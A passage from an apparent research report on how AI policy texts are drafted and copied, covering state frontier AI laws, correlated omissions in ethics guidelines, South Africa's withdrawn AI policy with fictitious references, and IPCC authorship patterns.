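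This evidence is incomplete because fourteen documents have no credits, and Wyoming, which copied the template outright, describes its contributors only as groups. At least 110 of the 565 people come from Colorado, so that state has a large effect on the percentages. A consultant who helped two states without a credit would not appear in the data. (Memon, the first author, co-wrote Washington's guidance and discloses it.) Still, a shared template explains the copied passages better than shared drafters do, because the template was public, three states used its text, and nearly everyone with a known employer worked outside the nonprofits.

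### Three state laws on frontier AI

Copying has also produced matching rules in California, New York and Illinois. Since 2025, all three have passed laws on developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful ones. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the newest, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's act and of New York's RAISE Act as amended. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as substantially modelled on the other two.

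The thresholds are useful evidence of copying because legislators working independently would be unlikely to choose the same specific figures. California's act applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used the same computing figure. The EU's AI Act uses a figure ten times lower.

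The three laws also share their central duty. According to DLA Piper (2026), developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The laws match each other much more closely than national AI strategies do.

California's act defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. The opening words come from NIST's hybrid definition, and the rest follows the OECD's 2023 revision. Legislators applied a definition of a system to a model, the same confusion that Sun and colleagues criticise. Illinois has probably repeated the mistake, since its definitions closely follow California's. The effect may be small, because the computing threshold mostly determines which models the law covers.

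Illinois also added provisions of its own. It is the only one of the three states to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting and a ban on local AI regulation. The firm describes an emerging common model, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see another addition to a patchwork of state laws. Both descriptions could be reasonable to a developer that has to comply in all three states, because the laws share core duties but differ in their additional ones.

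Kim found that copying between states' bills was rare and mostly limited to definitions. The three frontier laws are an exception, and Kim's collection ended in 2025, before Illinois passed its act. Three laws would not change the general pattern among the many that states have enacted, but they matter more than their number suggests because the three states make up, by legislators' estimate, about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

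The copying also seems to have been deliberate. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) calls the laws "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set", and Dougherty describes an effort to build a national standard from state laws. This differs from emulation because the legislators apparently expected matching laws to put more pressure on companies, and perhaps on Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have made the states' approach federal law and overridden other state rules.

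According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the draft also resembles the EU's AI Act because both follow the older pattern of product safety law. They define the product and the responsible companies, require checks before sale, and make companies report serious incidents. Lawyers in Washington and Brussels could each have taken this pattern from their own consumer goods rules. But the American draft requires an outside assessor to do the checks, while the EU, in the centre's account, lets manufacturers declare that they comply.

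It is less clear whether the same people advised on more than one of the state laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center infers coordination from the content of the laws and names nobody who worked on two of them. A later legislature could have produced the same match by editing the earlier public statutes. The audit requirement is a better place to look for shared advisers, because neither California nor New York had one to copy. The Obernolte and Trahan draft of 4 June included outside audits, and the Illinois bill had passed the legislature with audits in it by 9 June, when Edinger (2026) described it in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. The audit language in one may have been copied from the other, or the same advocates may have pressed for audits in both places.

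Public records could help settle this. California's legislative committees publish analyses that list a bill's sponsors and supporters, and Illinois publishes the slips on which people and organisations register their position on a bill. Those named in both states' records might have helped draft both bills, though a group can support a bill without writing any of it.

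## Whether shared drafting produces shared omissions

Illinois requires AI developers to hire outside auditors, but California and New York do not. If all three legislatures had copied one bill without audits, none of the three would have required them. A shared omission is an issue that several texts leave out. It is a correlated blind spot if they leave it out because they have a common source. Such blind spots are the main worry about having a few people draft AI documents for many governments. Simple arithmetic shows when the worry is serious, but there is less evidence on whether it describes the existing documents.

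### Six drafting bodies and one missing issue

Suppose six bodies each write a text about AI, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a certain issue. If they work independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07 per cent. If all six adopt one draft, they all miss the issue whenever the draft does, which is 30 per cent of the time. Most real cases probably lie in between. If the six share a draft one time in five and otherwise work separately, the chance that all of them miss the issue is

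0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.06

The chance of a shared omission is 6 per cent, more than 80 times what it would be if the bodies always drafted independently, even though they work separately most of the time.

| How the six bodies work | All six miss the issue | All six cover it | Average number of texts that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.07% | 12% | 1.8 |
| Sharing a draft one time in five | 6% | 23% | 1.8 |
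| Always sharing a draft | 30% | 70% | 1.8 |

The average is 1.8 texts in every row because sharing a draft does not make any single text worse. It raises both the chance that all six cover the issue and the chance that all six miss it.

Correlation therefore matters only where one text can make up for another's gap. The audit rule is such a case, because a developer that sells in all three states will probably run one audit for the whole company, so Californians get some benefit from the Illinois law. But if Georgia's school guidance omits a problem, Oregon's will not help a pupil in Atlanta, and a gap shared by six states does about as much harm as a different gap in each. For documents like these, the quality of the average text matters much more than whether the texts share a source.

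A gap can also do more harm when several countries share it. If six countries all fail to require companies to report a dangerous kind of accident, such accidents may go unnoticed. If one of the six did require reports, it could warn the other five.

### How many independent texts there are

AI guidelines with a common source are not independent cases, a difficulty known as Galton's problem, but researchers often count each guideline as a separate opinion. Ten committees that copied the same list have supplied roughly one opinion. If most guidelines mention transparency and few mention solidarity, that does not by itself show that most experts had considered both and judged transparency more important.

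Statisticians have a formula for the size of the problem. Let *n* be the number of texts and *r* the average correlation between any two of them, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. The effective number of independent texts is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from how the variance of an average, a measure of its uncertainty, depends on the number of texts. If the texts are independent, the variance is inversely proportional to *n*. If they are correlated, it is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so dividing *n* by that factor gives the number of independent texts whose average would be equally reliable.

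Jobin and colleagues counted principles in 84 documents. If the average correlation between those documents were 0.2, which is what sharing a draft one time in five produces, they would provide about as much information as five independent documents. The standard error of the share mentioning transparency, 87 per cent, would be about 15 percentage points instead of 4. Collecting more documents would hardly help, because at an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent documents cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, which is five here. Even 200 documents would be equivalent to about five.

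Nobody seems to have estimated the true correlation, so 0.2 is only an illustration. At 0.05, the 84 documents would be equivalent to about 16 independent ones. No correction is needed to say that 73 of the 84 documents mention transparency. The correction matters when someone treats that count as evidence of what experts would conclude independently. Ienca and Vayena came close to this when they told the Council of Europe's committee that the most common principles marked priorities for oversight.

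Some researchers make a crude correction for copying by counting identical texts once. The G20 copied its AI principles from the OECD, and the Berkman Klein Center's 2020 survey of 36 sets of principles included both texts. A later collection of 47 documents, which drew on the survey, counted them as one. This correction is easy, but it misses documents that copied only a paragraph or an idea.

The Marquis de Condorcet argued for a similar result about voting in 1785. If jurors decide independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. With five independent committees that are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 84 per cent of the time. If all five copied the same report, the figure would stay at 70 per cent.

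Later work relaxed the assumption of independence. The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still do better than its average member when votes are correlated, if the correlation is low enough. In a 2004 model by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, all jurors see the same evidence. However many jurors are added, the majority is never more likely to be right than the evidence is to point the right way. Committees that share no members but read the same few reports are in roughly this position. They might correct one another's misreadings, but they cannot correct a mistake in the reports.

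A good reply to this argument is that governments may share experts because those experts are better than the people each government would find alone. Suppose that a common group misses an issue 10 per cent of the time, while separate groups each miss it 30 per cent of the time. With the common group, the issue would be missing from an average of 0.6 of the six texts instead of 1.8, but the chance that it is missing from all six would rise from 0.07 per cent to 10 per cent. The common group would still do less harm overall unless a gap in all six texts were more than about three times as bad as six separate gaps. It is plausible that a missing accident-reporting rule would be that much worse, but not that most gaps in school guidance would be.

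The reply holds only if the common group is better. Experts who know most about how an AI system works may know little about how a benefits office uses it. Separate groups could also improve by reading one another's work, which would make their texts more alike without any shared drafters.

### What the guidelines leave out

Omissions are harder to count than topics because a researcher must first decide what the documents should contain. The results also depend heavily on how much attention to an issue counts as covering it.

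Sustainability, for example, was a principle in only 14 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, report that Thilo Hagendorff's earlier review of 21 prominent guidelines found it in 4 per cent. But Roche, Wall and Lewis (2022), in *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives*, searched 463 AI documents for words such as "sustainable" and found them in 49 per cent. The two smaller reviews counted documents that adopted sustainability as a principle, while a word search would also pick up a passing reference to sustainable growth. Whether AI documents overlook the environment depends on which test seems fairer.

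The evidence on work is similarly mixed. *Governing AI in the World of Work* analysed 245 ethics guidelines from public and private organisations with software that groups passages by subject. The software produced seven themes, none of them about work. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to search each guideline for discussion of work. Most raised concerns about it, but only a small minority mentioned the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets international labour standards, or those standards. Slightly more referred indirectly to the rights that the ILO treats as fundamental.

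The typical guideline mentions workers but not the main body of international law that protects them. Ignorance of the law is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, since the ILO is more than a century old and any trade union lawyer could have pointed to its standards. The drafters may have included few trade union lawyers, since unions had little representation even in the OECD's expert group. Or they may have seen no need to cite labour law in a voluntary document about software.

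The guidelines also tend to offer workers the same remedy. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the vast majority of documents that discuss work recommend retraining as protection against unemployment. The unions' committee at the OECD had complained about this narrow focus in 2018. A common source could explain the similarity, but so could politics, because retraining is the one response to job losses that employers, unions and finance ministries can all accept.

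Long-term risk looks like the most striking gap. Corrêa and colleagues studied 200 documents from 37 countries. Ten researchers coded the documents, and one person then reread them all for consistency. They classified 47 per cent as concerned with short-term problems, such as discrimination and privacy, and 52 per cent as concerned with both short-term and long-term problems. Only three documents (1.5 per cent) were mainly about the long term, all written by academic or non-profit organisations.

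The 1.5 per cent makes the neglect look greater than it is, because the 52 per cent also discussed long-term effects. But that category included documents about autonomous weapons, environmental damage, job losses and the need to update schools. Many of those may not have mentioned losing control of very capable AI systems, and the figures do not show how many did.

Corrêa and colleagues suggest four possible reasons why long-term risks get little attention. People in the field may think the problems are not real, not urgent, or less pressing than others, or they may not know about them. Only the last is a blind spot. Members of the EU's expert group knew about long-term risks when the group cut its section on them to a footnote, and some thought the risks unrealistic.

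Guidelines can also leave out who is supposed to act. *Hidden Agents, Explicit Obligations* (2025) examined 87 guidelines using transitivity analysis, a linguistic method that records who does what to whom in each clause. It identified 11 kinds of agent in 6,935 statements that contained words of obligation. The most frequent were the organisations that use AI systems, the developers that build them, and the systems themselves. But the guidelines overwhelmingly implied developers' and users' responsibility without stating it. For example, a guideline might call for "regular testing for bias" without mentioning who should do or pay for the testing.

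*Agency in AI Ethics Guidelines* (Griffin, 2024) makes the database public, so others can check the coding. The database would also be good for testing shared drafting, since finding the same sentence in two guidelines, with the same agent left out, would suggest copying. If there are no such matches, the omissions can be explained without a common source. Officials often leave out who must act, and committees agree more easily that something should happen than on who must do it. In a company's own guidelines, readers may also be able to tell who is responsible without being told.

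### Who was missing from the drafting

These gaps would make sense if the same kinds of people had written most of the documents. Of the 200 documents collected by Corrêa and colleagues, 58 came from the United States, 24 from Britain and 20 from Germany. South America, Africa and Oceania together produced less than 4.5 per cent. Governments and private companies each produced about a quarter.

About two-thirds of the documents named no author, so it is impossible to check most of them for shared drafters. For the rest, the researchers used software to guess each author's gender from first name and probable nationality, and classed 549 of the 830 names as male. They warn that the software makes mistakes and cannot recognise non-binary people.

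The regional figures partly reflect where the researchers looked. They started from two online inventories, of 167 and 90 documents, then searched the web for texts in English or four other European languages. China published more AI research papers than the United States in 2019 but has only 11 of the 200 documents, and India has one. Corrêa and colleagues argue that debates about AI ethics exist in the countries missing from the sample, in forms their search did not cover. For instance, 17 of the African Union's 55 members had data protection laws, and Mauritius had a national AI strategy.

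Roche and colleagues examined whether the documents discuss poorer countries at all. They searched every AI document in a collection kept by the Council of Europe up to May 2021 for 11 groups of terms, including "developing countries", "Africa", "India" and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A third of the 463 documents contained none of them. Terms for the developing world appeared in 22 per cent, and "Global South" and its variants in 5.4 per cent.

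Each document's score is its number of matches divided by its number of different words, to allow for length. Only 43 documents scored above 2 per cent. UN bodies, chiefly UNESCO, contributed the most to this group. Britain contributed none, although it is one of the largest sources in the collection. The United States and the Council of Europe produced 38 per cent of the documents with no matches.

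This suggests that membership affects content, since almost every country belongs to UNESCO. But the UN created the Sustainable Development Goals, so its agencies would use that vocabulary regardless of who sat on their committees. A match also does not mean that a document takes poorer countries seriously, and the lack of one is not always a fault, since a guide for Finnish hospitals has little reason to mention Latin America. The finding is more worrying for texts that present their principles as universal, and 41 per cent of the documents with no matches were sets of principles, guidelines or charters.

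Drafters can also leave out groups within their own countries. Of the 47 documents in the collection that counted the OECD and G20 texts once, 38 per cent report that the drafters consulted outside groups, and 9 per cent that they involved ordinary citizens. Documents from private companies are the least likely to report consultation. Documents that report consultation tend to be more comprehensive and easier to apply, but consultation might not be the cause, because better-funded projects may both consult more and produce more thorough, usable documents. Some drafters may also have consulted people without recording it.

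*Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence* argues that when drafters write broad principles without involving the people affected, those people end up with a disproportionate share of the work. One of its examples is the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a voluntary document from 2022, which calls for plain-language notices telling people that an automated system is in use. A notice helps someone with the time and knowledge to challenge a decision, but a person applying for emergency housing may have neither, and would probably have told the drafters so if consulted.

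The surveys are not independent of one another. Roche and colleagues first reported gaps on the Global South and on women after studying the same 84 documents as Jobin and colleagues, and the other surveys often include the same famous texts. When several surveys find that guidelines neglect labour rights or Africa, their findings rest partly on the same documents. Counting them as separate confirmations would repeat the mistake that Galton complained about.

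### General-purpose AI as a test

One way to look for a shared omission is to ask whether the texts of 2019 to 2021 prepared governments for the rise of general-purpose AI models. Companies train these models once and then adapt them, or let others adapt them, for thousands of uses. Much of the public debate about AI is now about them.

The OECD, the European Commission and UNESCO mostly did not address general-purpose models that generate text and images. The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system left out text and images as outputs. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act required companies to disclose chatbots and deepfakes, but most of its duties depended on a system's intended purpose, such as sorting job applications. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and the proposal had no rules for companies that supply such models. UNESCO's November 2021 Recommendation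 mentioned software that processes language, but its examples were automatic translation and voice assistants.

The drafters of 2019 had a good excuse, since it would have been hard to predict from GPT-2 that a single model would later run inside thousands of products. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early model that could write plausible paragraphs on many subjects, in February 2019, the month in which the OECD's expert group held its last meeting. The group did have access to the people building such models, because one of its members, Jack Clark, worked for OpenAI.

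The excuse is weaker for 2021. Selected developers had been able to use GPT-3, which could do many tasks from a written instruction, since mid-2020. In August 2021, Stanford researchers published a report on what they called "foundation models" and warned that a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it. In November, the EU governments negotiating the AI Act added an article on general-purpose systems to their draft, but mainly to state that supplying such a system would not by itself bring a company under the Act. By then the omission was becoming a policy choice. The final Act of 2024 put duties on the suppliers of these models.

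The Beijing AI Principles, which a Chinese research academy published in May 2019, a few days after the OECD's ministers adopted theirs, called for continuing research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. This shows that a drafting body could include very capable AI in its principles in 2019. But the Beijing text did not address the more immediate problem either, which was how to divide responsibility between the supplier of a model and the many firms that build on it.

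This gap can be explained without shared drafters. UNESCO's text had its own definition of AI, and its expert group had no known members in common with the OECD's or the EU's, yet the text had the same gap. The best explanation, at least for 2019, is that almost nobody foresaw the problem. Copying may still have prolonged the gap, as in the American act that kept the OECD's 2019 wording.

This is only one issue, and it stands out only because general-purpose models became important. A fair test would also include issues that the drafters worried about unnecessarily and issues they covered so well that people have forgotten the danger.

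### Three causes of a shared gap

Several texts may share a gap because the same people wrote them, because different people with similar backgrounds wrote them, or because nobody yet knew about the issue. If the same people wrote them, governments could replace some of the drafters. If the drafters only had similar backgrounds, replacing one professor of AI ethics with another would achieve little, and the committee would need someone such as a nurse or a labour inspector. If nobody knew about the issue, only later revision can help.

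Each cause fits at least one case. The EU group's deletion of a section on long-term risks is the best example of a decision by particular people that could spread through documents citing their text. The neglect of ILO standards looks more like a result of the drafters' similar backgrounds. The 2019 texts lack rules on general-purpose models mainly because people knew too little about such models at the time.

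Comparing three groups of texts from the same period could separate the causes of shared omissions. The first group would share drafters. The second would have different drafters with similar jobs, training and nationalities. The third would have drafters from other backgrounds, such as unions, patients' groups or governments outside the usual circles.

| Cause of the gap | Texts with shared drafters | Texts by different but similar people | Texts by people from other backgrounds |
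|---|---|---|---|
| The same people wrote the texts | common | less common | less common |
| Similar people wrote the texts | common | common | less common |
| Nobody knew about the issue | common | common | common |

The researcher would have to choose the issues before reading the texts, because otherwise it would be easy to pick gaps already known to be widespread. Consultation responses, court cases and records of AI accidents would be good sources of issues and would also give a date for each. If a trade union raised a problem in a public consultation and the final text omitted it, the drafters cannot have been unaware of it. The public comments on the EU group's draft guidelines would be an obvious starting point.

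The comparison would also need to go issue by issue, because some issues are harder to notice than others, and this alone can make independent texts look correlated. Suppose that six bodies work separately, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of missing any of the easy half of the issues and a 55 per cent chance of missing any of the hard half. The average chance of a miss is still 30 per cent, but the correlation between any two texts' omissions, measured across all the issues, is about 0.3. That is higher than in the example where the bodies shared a draft one time in five.

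The chance that all six texts miss an issue is 1.4 per cent in this case, compared with 6 per cent when they sometimes share a draft. The chance of a gap in every text can therefore differ greatly even when the correlation between pairs of texts is similar. A researcher who looked only at pairs might blame shared drafters for gaps caused by the difficulty of the issues, and might misjudge how often all the texts miss the same issue.

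Deliberate omissions need separate treatment. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and the Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence. Governments wanted to keep control of those matters, so choosing different experts would not have changed these exclusions. Hagendorff's review also found that guidelines paid little attention to military AI, and some of their drafters probably regarded it as somebody else's job.

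A study like this would work for only a minority of texts, because so many do not name their authors. American school guidance might be the best place to try it, because many of the documents credit their contributors and the states wrote them within about three years of one another. But most of the known contributors worked in education, so there may be too few documents by people from other backgrounds to fill the last group.

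### Language models as a common drafter

Until recently, a shared drafter was a person or an organisation. Officials can now ask a language model to suggest topics, edit a text or write a first draft, and the same few models are available to almost every ministry. Two governments that have never shared an adviser could therefore use the same model.

Legislators began openly using ChatGPT to draft bills soon after its release. In January 2023, a Massachusetts state senator introduced a bill to regulate generative AI and disclosed in its title that ChatGPT had helped draft it. A few months later, members of Costa Rica's congress introduced an AI bill written with ChatGPT. Both bills were partly demonstrations, and the legislators wanted people to know they had used ChatGPT.

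South Africa's case was accidental. The cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in the spring of 2026, and the government published it on 10 April for two months of public comment, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). On 24 April the organisation Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the draft. The next day News24 reported that some of its references did not exist. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that at least six of the 86-page document's 67 references were fictitious.

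Malatsi withdrew the policy on 26 April. He thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them (Peyton, 2026, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*). At a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the policy without disclosing it. But she traced the false references to a document from Chile, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background.

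When the committee's chair asked whether the false references in the South African policy came from the Chilean document, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it because the investigation was still under way. If they did, this would be an unusually clear case of text reuse, since two governments are very unlikely to invent the same nonexistent sources separately. Anyone with both documents could find out by comparing their reference lists. If the Chilean document does not contain the references, they probably came from the translation or the editing.

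The case shows that a language model can be used in drafting a national policy without the minister's knowledge, though not that the model caused an omission. The department's checks missed both the false references and the use of AI, and the cabinet approved the text. A researcher looking for shared drafters on a list of contributors would not have found ChatGPT.

False references are also much easier to discover than missing topics. A journalist can look up 67 sources in an afternoon and find that some do not exist. If a model had suggested a list of AI risks and left one out, the policy would have looked complete, and no search would have revealed the gap. Two ministries using the same model would probably get different invented sources, because a model's answers vary with the question and from one attempt to the next, but they would be more likely to get similar lists of risks.

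Language models learn from published text, including governments' ethics guidelines. Given a short request for AI principles, a model will probably list transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy and safety, the principles that appear most often in those guidelines. If a ministry adopts the answer, it adds another document with the usual list, which later models may learn from. This is a reasonable worry, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in AI policy.

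A model could also reduce shared omissions, depending on how officials use it. A good model has been trained on far more labour law than most AI committees have read, and could list relevant ILO standards in seconds if someone asked what a draft had left out. As with human experts, a common adviser that misses less than the local alternatives will improve the average text but make any remaining gaps more likely to appear everywhere.

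South Africa's department has since asked seven unpaid outside experts to review the policy, though officials will still write it. At the May hearing, the department planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. By October the target had slipped, and the text was due before the cabinet by March (van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). In November, officials told the parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft (Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). Until officials brief the committee, members of parliament cannot ask whether the Chilean document or ChatGPT is still among the sources.

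## Benefits of common drafting and ways to limit its risks

South Africa is rewriting its AI policy with seven unpaid outside experts. A smaller state might struggle to find that many, and could reasonably prefer a text that specialists elsewhere have already written. It would risk copying their mistakes but gain several benefits it could not easily get alone.

### What governments gain by drafting together

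Most obviously, common drafting saves money and experts' time. When many bodies work on the same subject, a poorer state must spread its few experts and its travel budget across all of them, and each body must find its own specialists in machine learning. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew this lesson from environmental policy, where hundreds of overlapping agreements have made participation harder for rich and poor countries alike.

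Common texts also help rules work together across borders. If two countries define an AI system in the same way and accept the same safety tests, a company needs to test its product only once. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that needless differences between countries' rules raise costs, slow the spread of AI and let companies exploit the weakest rules. Rules drafted separately can even contradict each other. From 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree to phase them down.

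Kerry and colleagues also say that the shared work of experts at the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI helped governments agree faster. The dates are consistent with this. The G20 welcomed the OECD's wording within weeks, and in 2023 the G7 based its code of conduct on commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies a few months earlier. But these texts were voluntary, which makes agreement easier whoever drafts them, and the number of parties probably matters more. Cihon and colleagues note that in the 1947 trade talks, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent, while in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent.

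A minister may also find one report easier to use than several that disagree. Some members of the OECD's Futures group had complained about contrasting advice. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has suffered from too little coordination between the separate working groups that write its reports on the physical science, impacts and mitigation of climate change. Its 2007 impacts report contained a mistake about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting, which damaged the panel's reputation. Venturini, De Pryck and Ackland (2022), in *Bridging in network organisations*, suggest that closer contact with the physical scientists could have prevented the mistake. People who sit on two bodies can therefore catch mistakes as well as spread them.

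### One central body or a network of bodies

Governments could pursue these benefits through a single world institution or through the many forums they already have. Cihon and colleagues argue that a central body could keep policies consistent and influence other organisations. Since the World Trade Organization was set up, for example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. But a central body would take years to create, and they conclude that a poorly designed one could block better efforts and be worse than fragmentation. For now, they recommend watching whether the existing forums coordinate themselves.

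Kerry and colleagues prefer a network of forums because if one stalls, others can carry on, and when two duplicate each other's work, governments can see which approach does better. Andrea Renda, one of the four co-authors, was a member of both the EU's expert group and the OECD's Futures group, which gives him direct knowledge of the network and some reason to favor it.

The argument that multiple forums make governance more resilient depends on the forums working independently. Cihon and colleagues point out that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once, which can happen when bodies copy one draft. Kerry and colleagues' main example of a successful network is the route from the G7 through the OECD to the G20, which was fast but produced one text with several endorsements. A single world body that commissioned five separate drafts would be better protected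 against a shared omission than 20 bodies that adapted the OECD's text.

Powerful interests can influence both a central drafting body and a network of separate ones. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, while a network favours organisations that can afford to attend every meeting. Google's staff have sat on most of the main expert bodies, so spreading the work across many bodies has evidently not kept large companies out.

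A network lets dissatisfied groups leave. Campaigners against landmines gave up on the official disarmament forum and obtained a ban through a separate treaty. However, Cihon and colleagues report that the United States has led most of the successful moves from one forum to another. Rich countries moved the subject of intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialised agency, and then to the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing countries.

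### Early choices and other people's terms

The main objection to common drafting is that early choices are hard to change. Cihon and colleagues trace one such choice, which may have been a good one, through four environmental agreements. A European-led convention on air pollution used numerical targets with deadlines, and the negotiators of the ozone treaty borrowed the method. The negotiators of the Kyoto climate agreement took it from the ozone treaty, and most countries still express their pledges under the Paris Agreement in the same form.

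AI principles show some of the same persistence. The OECD has revised its Recommendation twice but kept the same five principles. A newcomer with a different concern therefore has to fit it under an existing heading, as Fritz and Giardini had to do with China's rules.

### Who has influence in the climate panel

The longest-running comparison is the IPCC, which has advised governments since 1988 and recruits new author teams for each assessment. It reviews published research, whereas most of the AI bodies choose principles. Climate modelling also has a tight core of influential authors. Asatani and colleagues did not find one in AI, so insiders may have less power in AI policy.

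*Actors, activities, and forms of authority in the IPCC* (Hughes, 2024) draws on 12 years of research, including 41 interviews and observation of the panel's meetings. Only 28 countries sent delegates to the first session. Australian and American delegates pressed for peer review and the use of subject specialists, and the first chairman asked members to argue scientifically. These are sensible rules for a scientific body, but they favour delegates who already know this style of argument. Of the panel's 195 member governments, about half regularly send representatives, and roughly a quarter take an active part. At one meeting in 2010, ten countries made 276 of the 433 interventions from the floor. Seven of the ten had a national on the panel's bureau, which manages the reports.

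Technical support units, the small teams that run each working group's report, have much of the influence over the text. They help select the authors, guide them through the process, and edit and harmonise their chapters. Their staff are the only people in the IPCC who work on a report full time. The rich country that supplies one of a working group's two chairs pays for the unit and usually houses it. Britain and the United States hosted ten of the 18 units in the first six assessments. The others were in Canada, the Soviet Union and four western European countries. A developing country that supplies the other chair can still have much less control over the daily work.

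In 1990, fewer than 20 per cent of IPCC authors came from institutions in the global south, and fewer than 10 per cent were women, according to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*. For the seventh assessment, due by 2029, 42 per cent come from the global south and 46 per cent are women. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, reports that Britain and the United States still supply the most authors, with 59 and 55.

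Influence over the content was more concentrated than the author lists suggest, at least in the fifth assessment. *Narrowing the climate field* (Hughes and Paterson, 2017) examined the 279 people who wrote its report on mitigation. Of the report's citations to its own authors' work, 53 per cent went to 38 people. Another 71 received none, and 49 of them were from the global south. One Austrian research institute, IIASA, was especially well connected. Just over half of those who wrote the report's summary for policymakers had worked there or had written papers with someone who had.

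Some of this is to be expected when leading researchers are chosen, because they do much of the work and so cite one another. It is more worrying that the people who assess the evidence also decide what some of it will be about. Authors often wrote papers to fill gaps they had noticed during an assessment, and could then cite those papers in the same report or the next one. The whole writing team for the chapter on agriculture and forestry published an article together, and for four of the 17 members it was their only work cited in the report.

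### Changing who is in the room

Open calls for members let people apply even if officials would not have thought of them. The UN used one for its scientific panel on AI, which has no members in common with its earlier advisory body. The IPCC's call is less open, because a government office in each country decides which nominations the bureau can choose from. This exposes the process to politics. In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew from an IPCC meeting and told federal climate scientists to stop work on the assessment. The American oceans and atmosphere agency, NOAA, had eight authors on the previous assessment and one on the new one, who has since retired.

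Geographical balance also adds less diversity than it appears to if the members trained in the same places. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera et al.) found that most of the mitigation authors had trained in Britain or the United States, whatever countries they formally represented. The pattern extends beyond climate. Many UN bodies have formal procedures for choosing experts and seek members from every region, but *Governing with Evidence* (Day, Dunton and Hamel, 2026) concludes that expertise from industrialised countries still tends to shape the questions and the choice of data.

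Term limits and rotation are meant to prevent a permanent inner circle. In the IPCC's fifth assessment, 73 per cent of authors were new, but only 32 per cent of the 44 most cited or best connected mitigation authors were new. Hughes and Paterson chose the 44 partly by counting citations, which favours senior people, so this difference does not prove that experience brought them influence. Some authors thought it did, and Venturini and colleagues quote one who complained of an "insider outsider problem", in which a small group kept its leading roles from one assessment to the next. The IPCC has since required a mixture of new and experienced authors. It has good reason to keep some veterans because they remember earlier disputes and know how the process works.

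For AI, strict term limits would probably achieve little, because few people have sat on more than one of the main expert bodies. They could also increase the influence of permanent staff, who would remain as experts rotated out. A limit on repeat invitations to companies would address the overlap that does appear in the lists, but it would exclude some of the few firms that build the most advanced models.

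None of these measures changes the starting draft. A new member reviewing the OECD Principles will receive the same five principles as their predecessor and will spend most of the meetings amending them. The same is true of national officials who begin with a published template, and replacing all of them would not change what the template leaves out.

### Publishing drafts, interests and disagreements

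Published records let outsiders see who changed what, though they do not directly affect the membership or the first draft. The best evidence again comes from the IPCC. Governments submitted 4,954 comments on the draft summary of its 2022 mitigation report, and the panel published them with the draft and the names of each chapter's authors. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, matched comments to the authors responsible for that part of the text. The estimated chance that these authors would act on a comment was 43 per cent when they included no university authors from the commenting government's country, and 63 per cent when about a third of them came from that country.

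Crippa and Bayer attribute the difference to career incentives, since governments control appointments and research money. Another explanation is that governments write better comments on subjects in which their own scientists are strong. The analysis accounts for general differences between countries and between passages, but not for a country's strength in a particular subject. In a survey experiment, 225 IPCC authors judged invented comments with randomly assigned nationalities and showed no preference for comments from their own government. Crippa and Bayer think favouritism may disappear when one person is clearly responsible for a decision. If so, recording which member handled each comment might help, although the result could also mean there was no favouritism to begin with.

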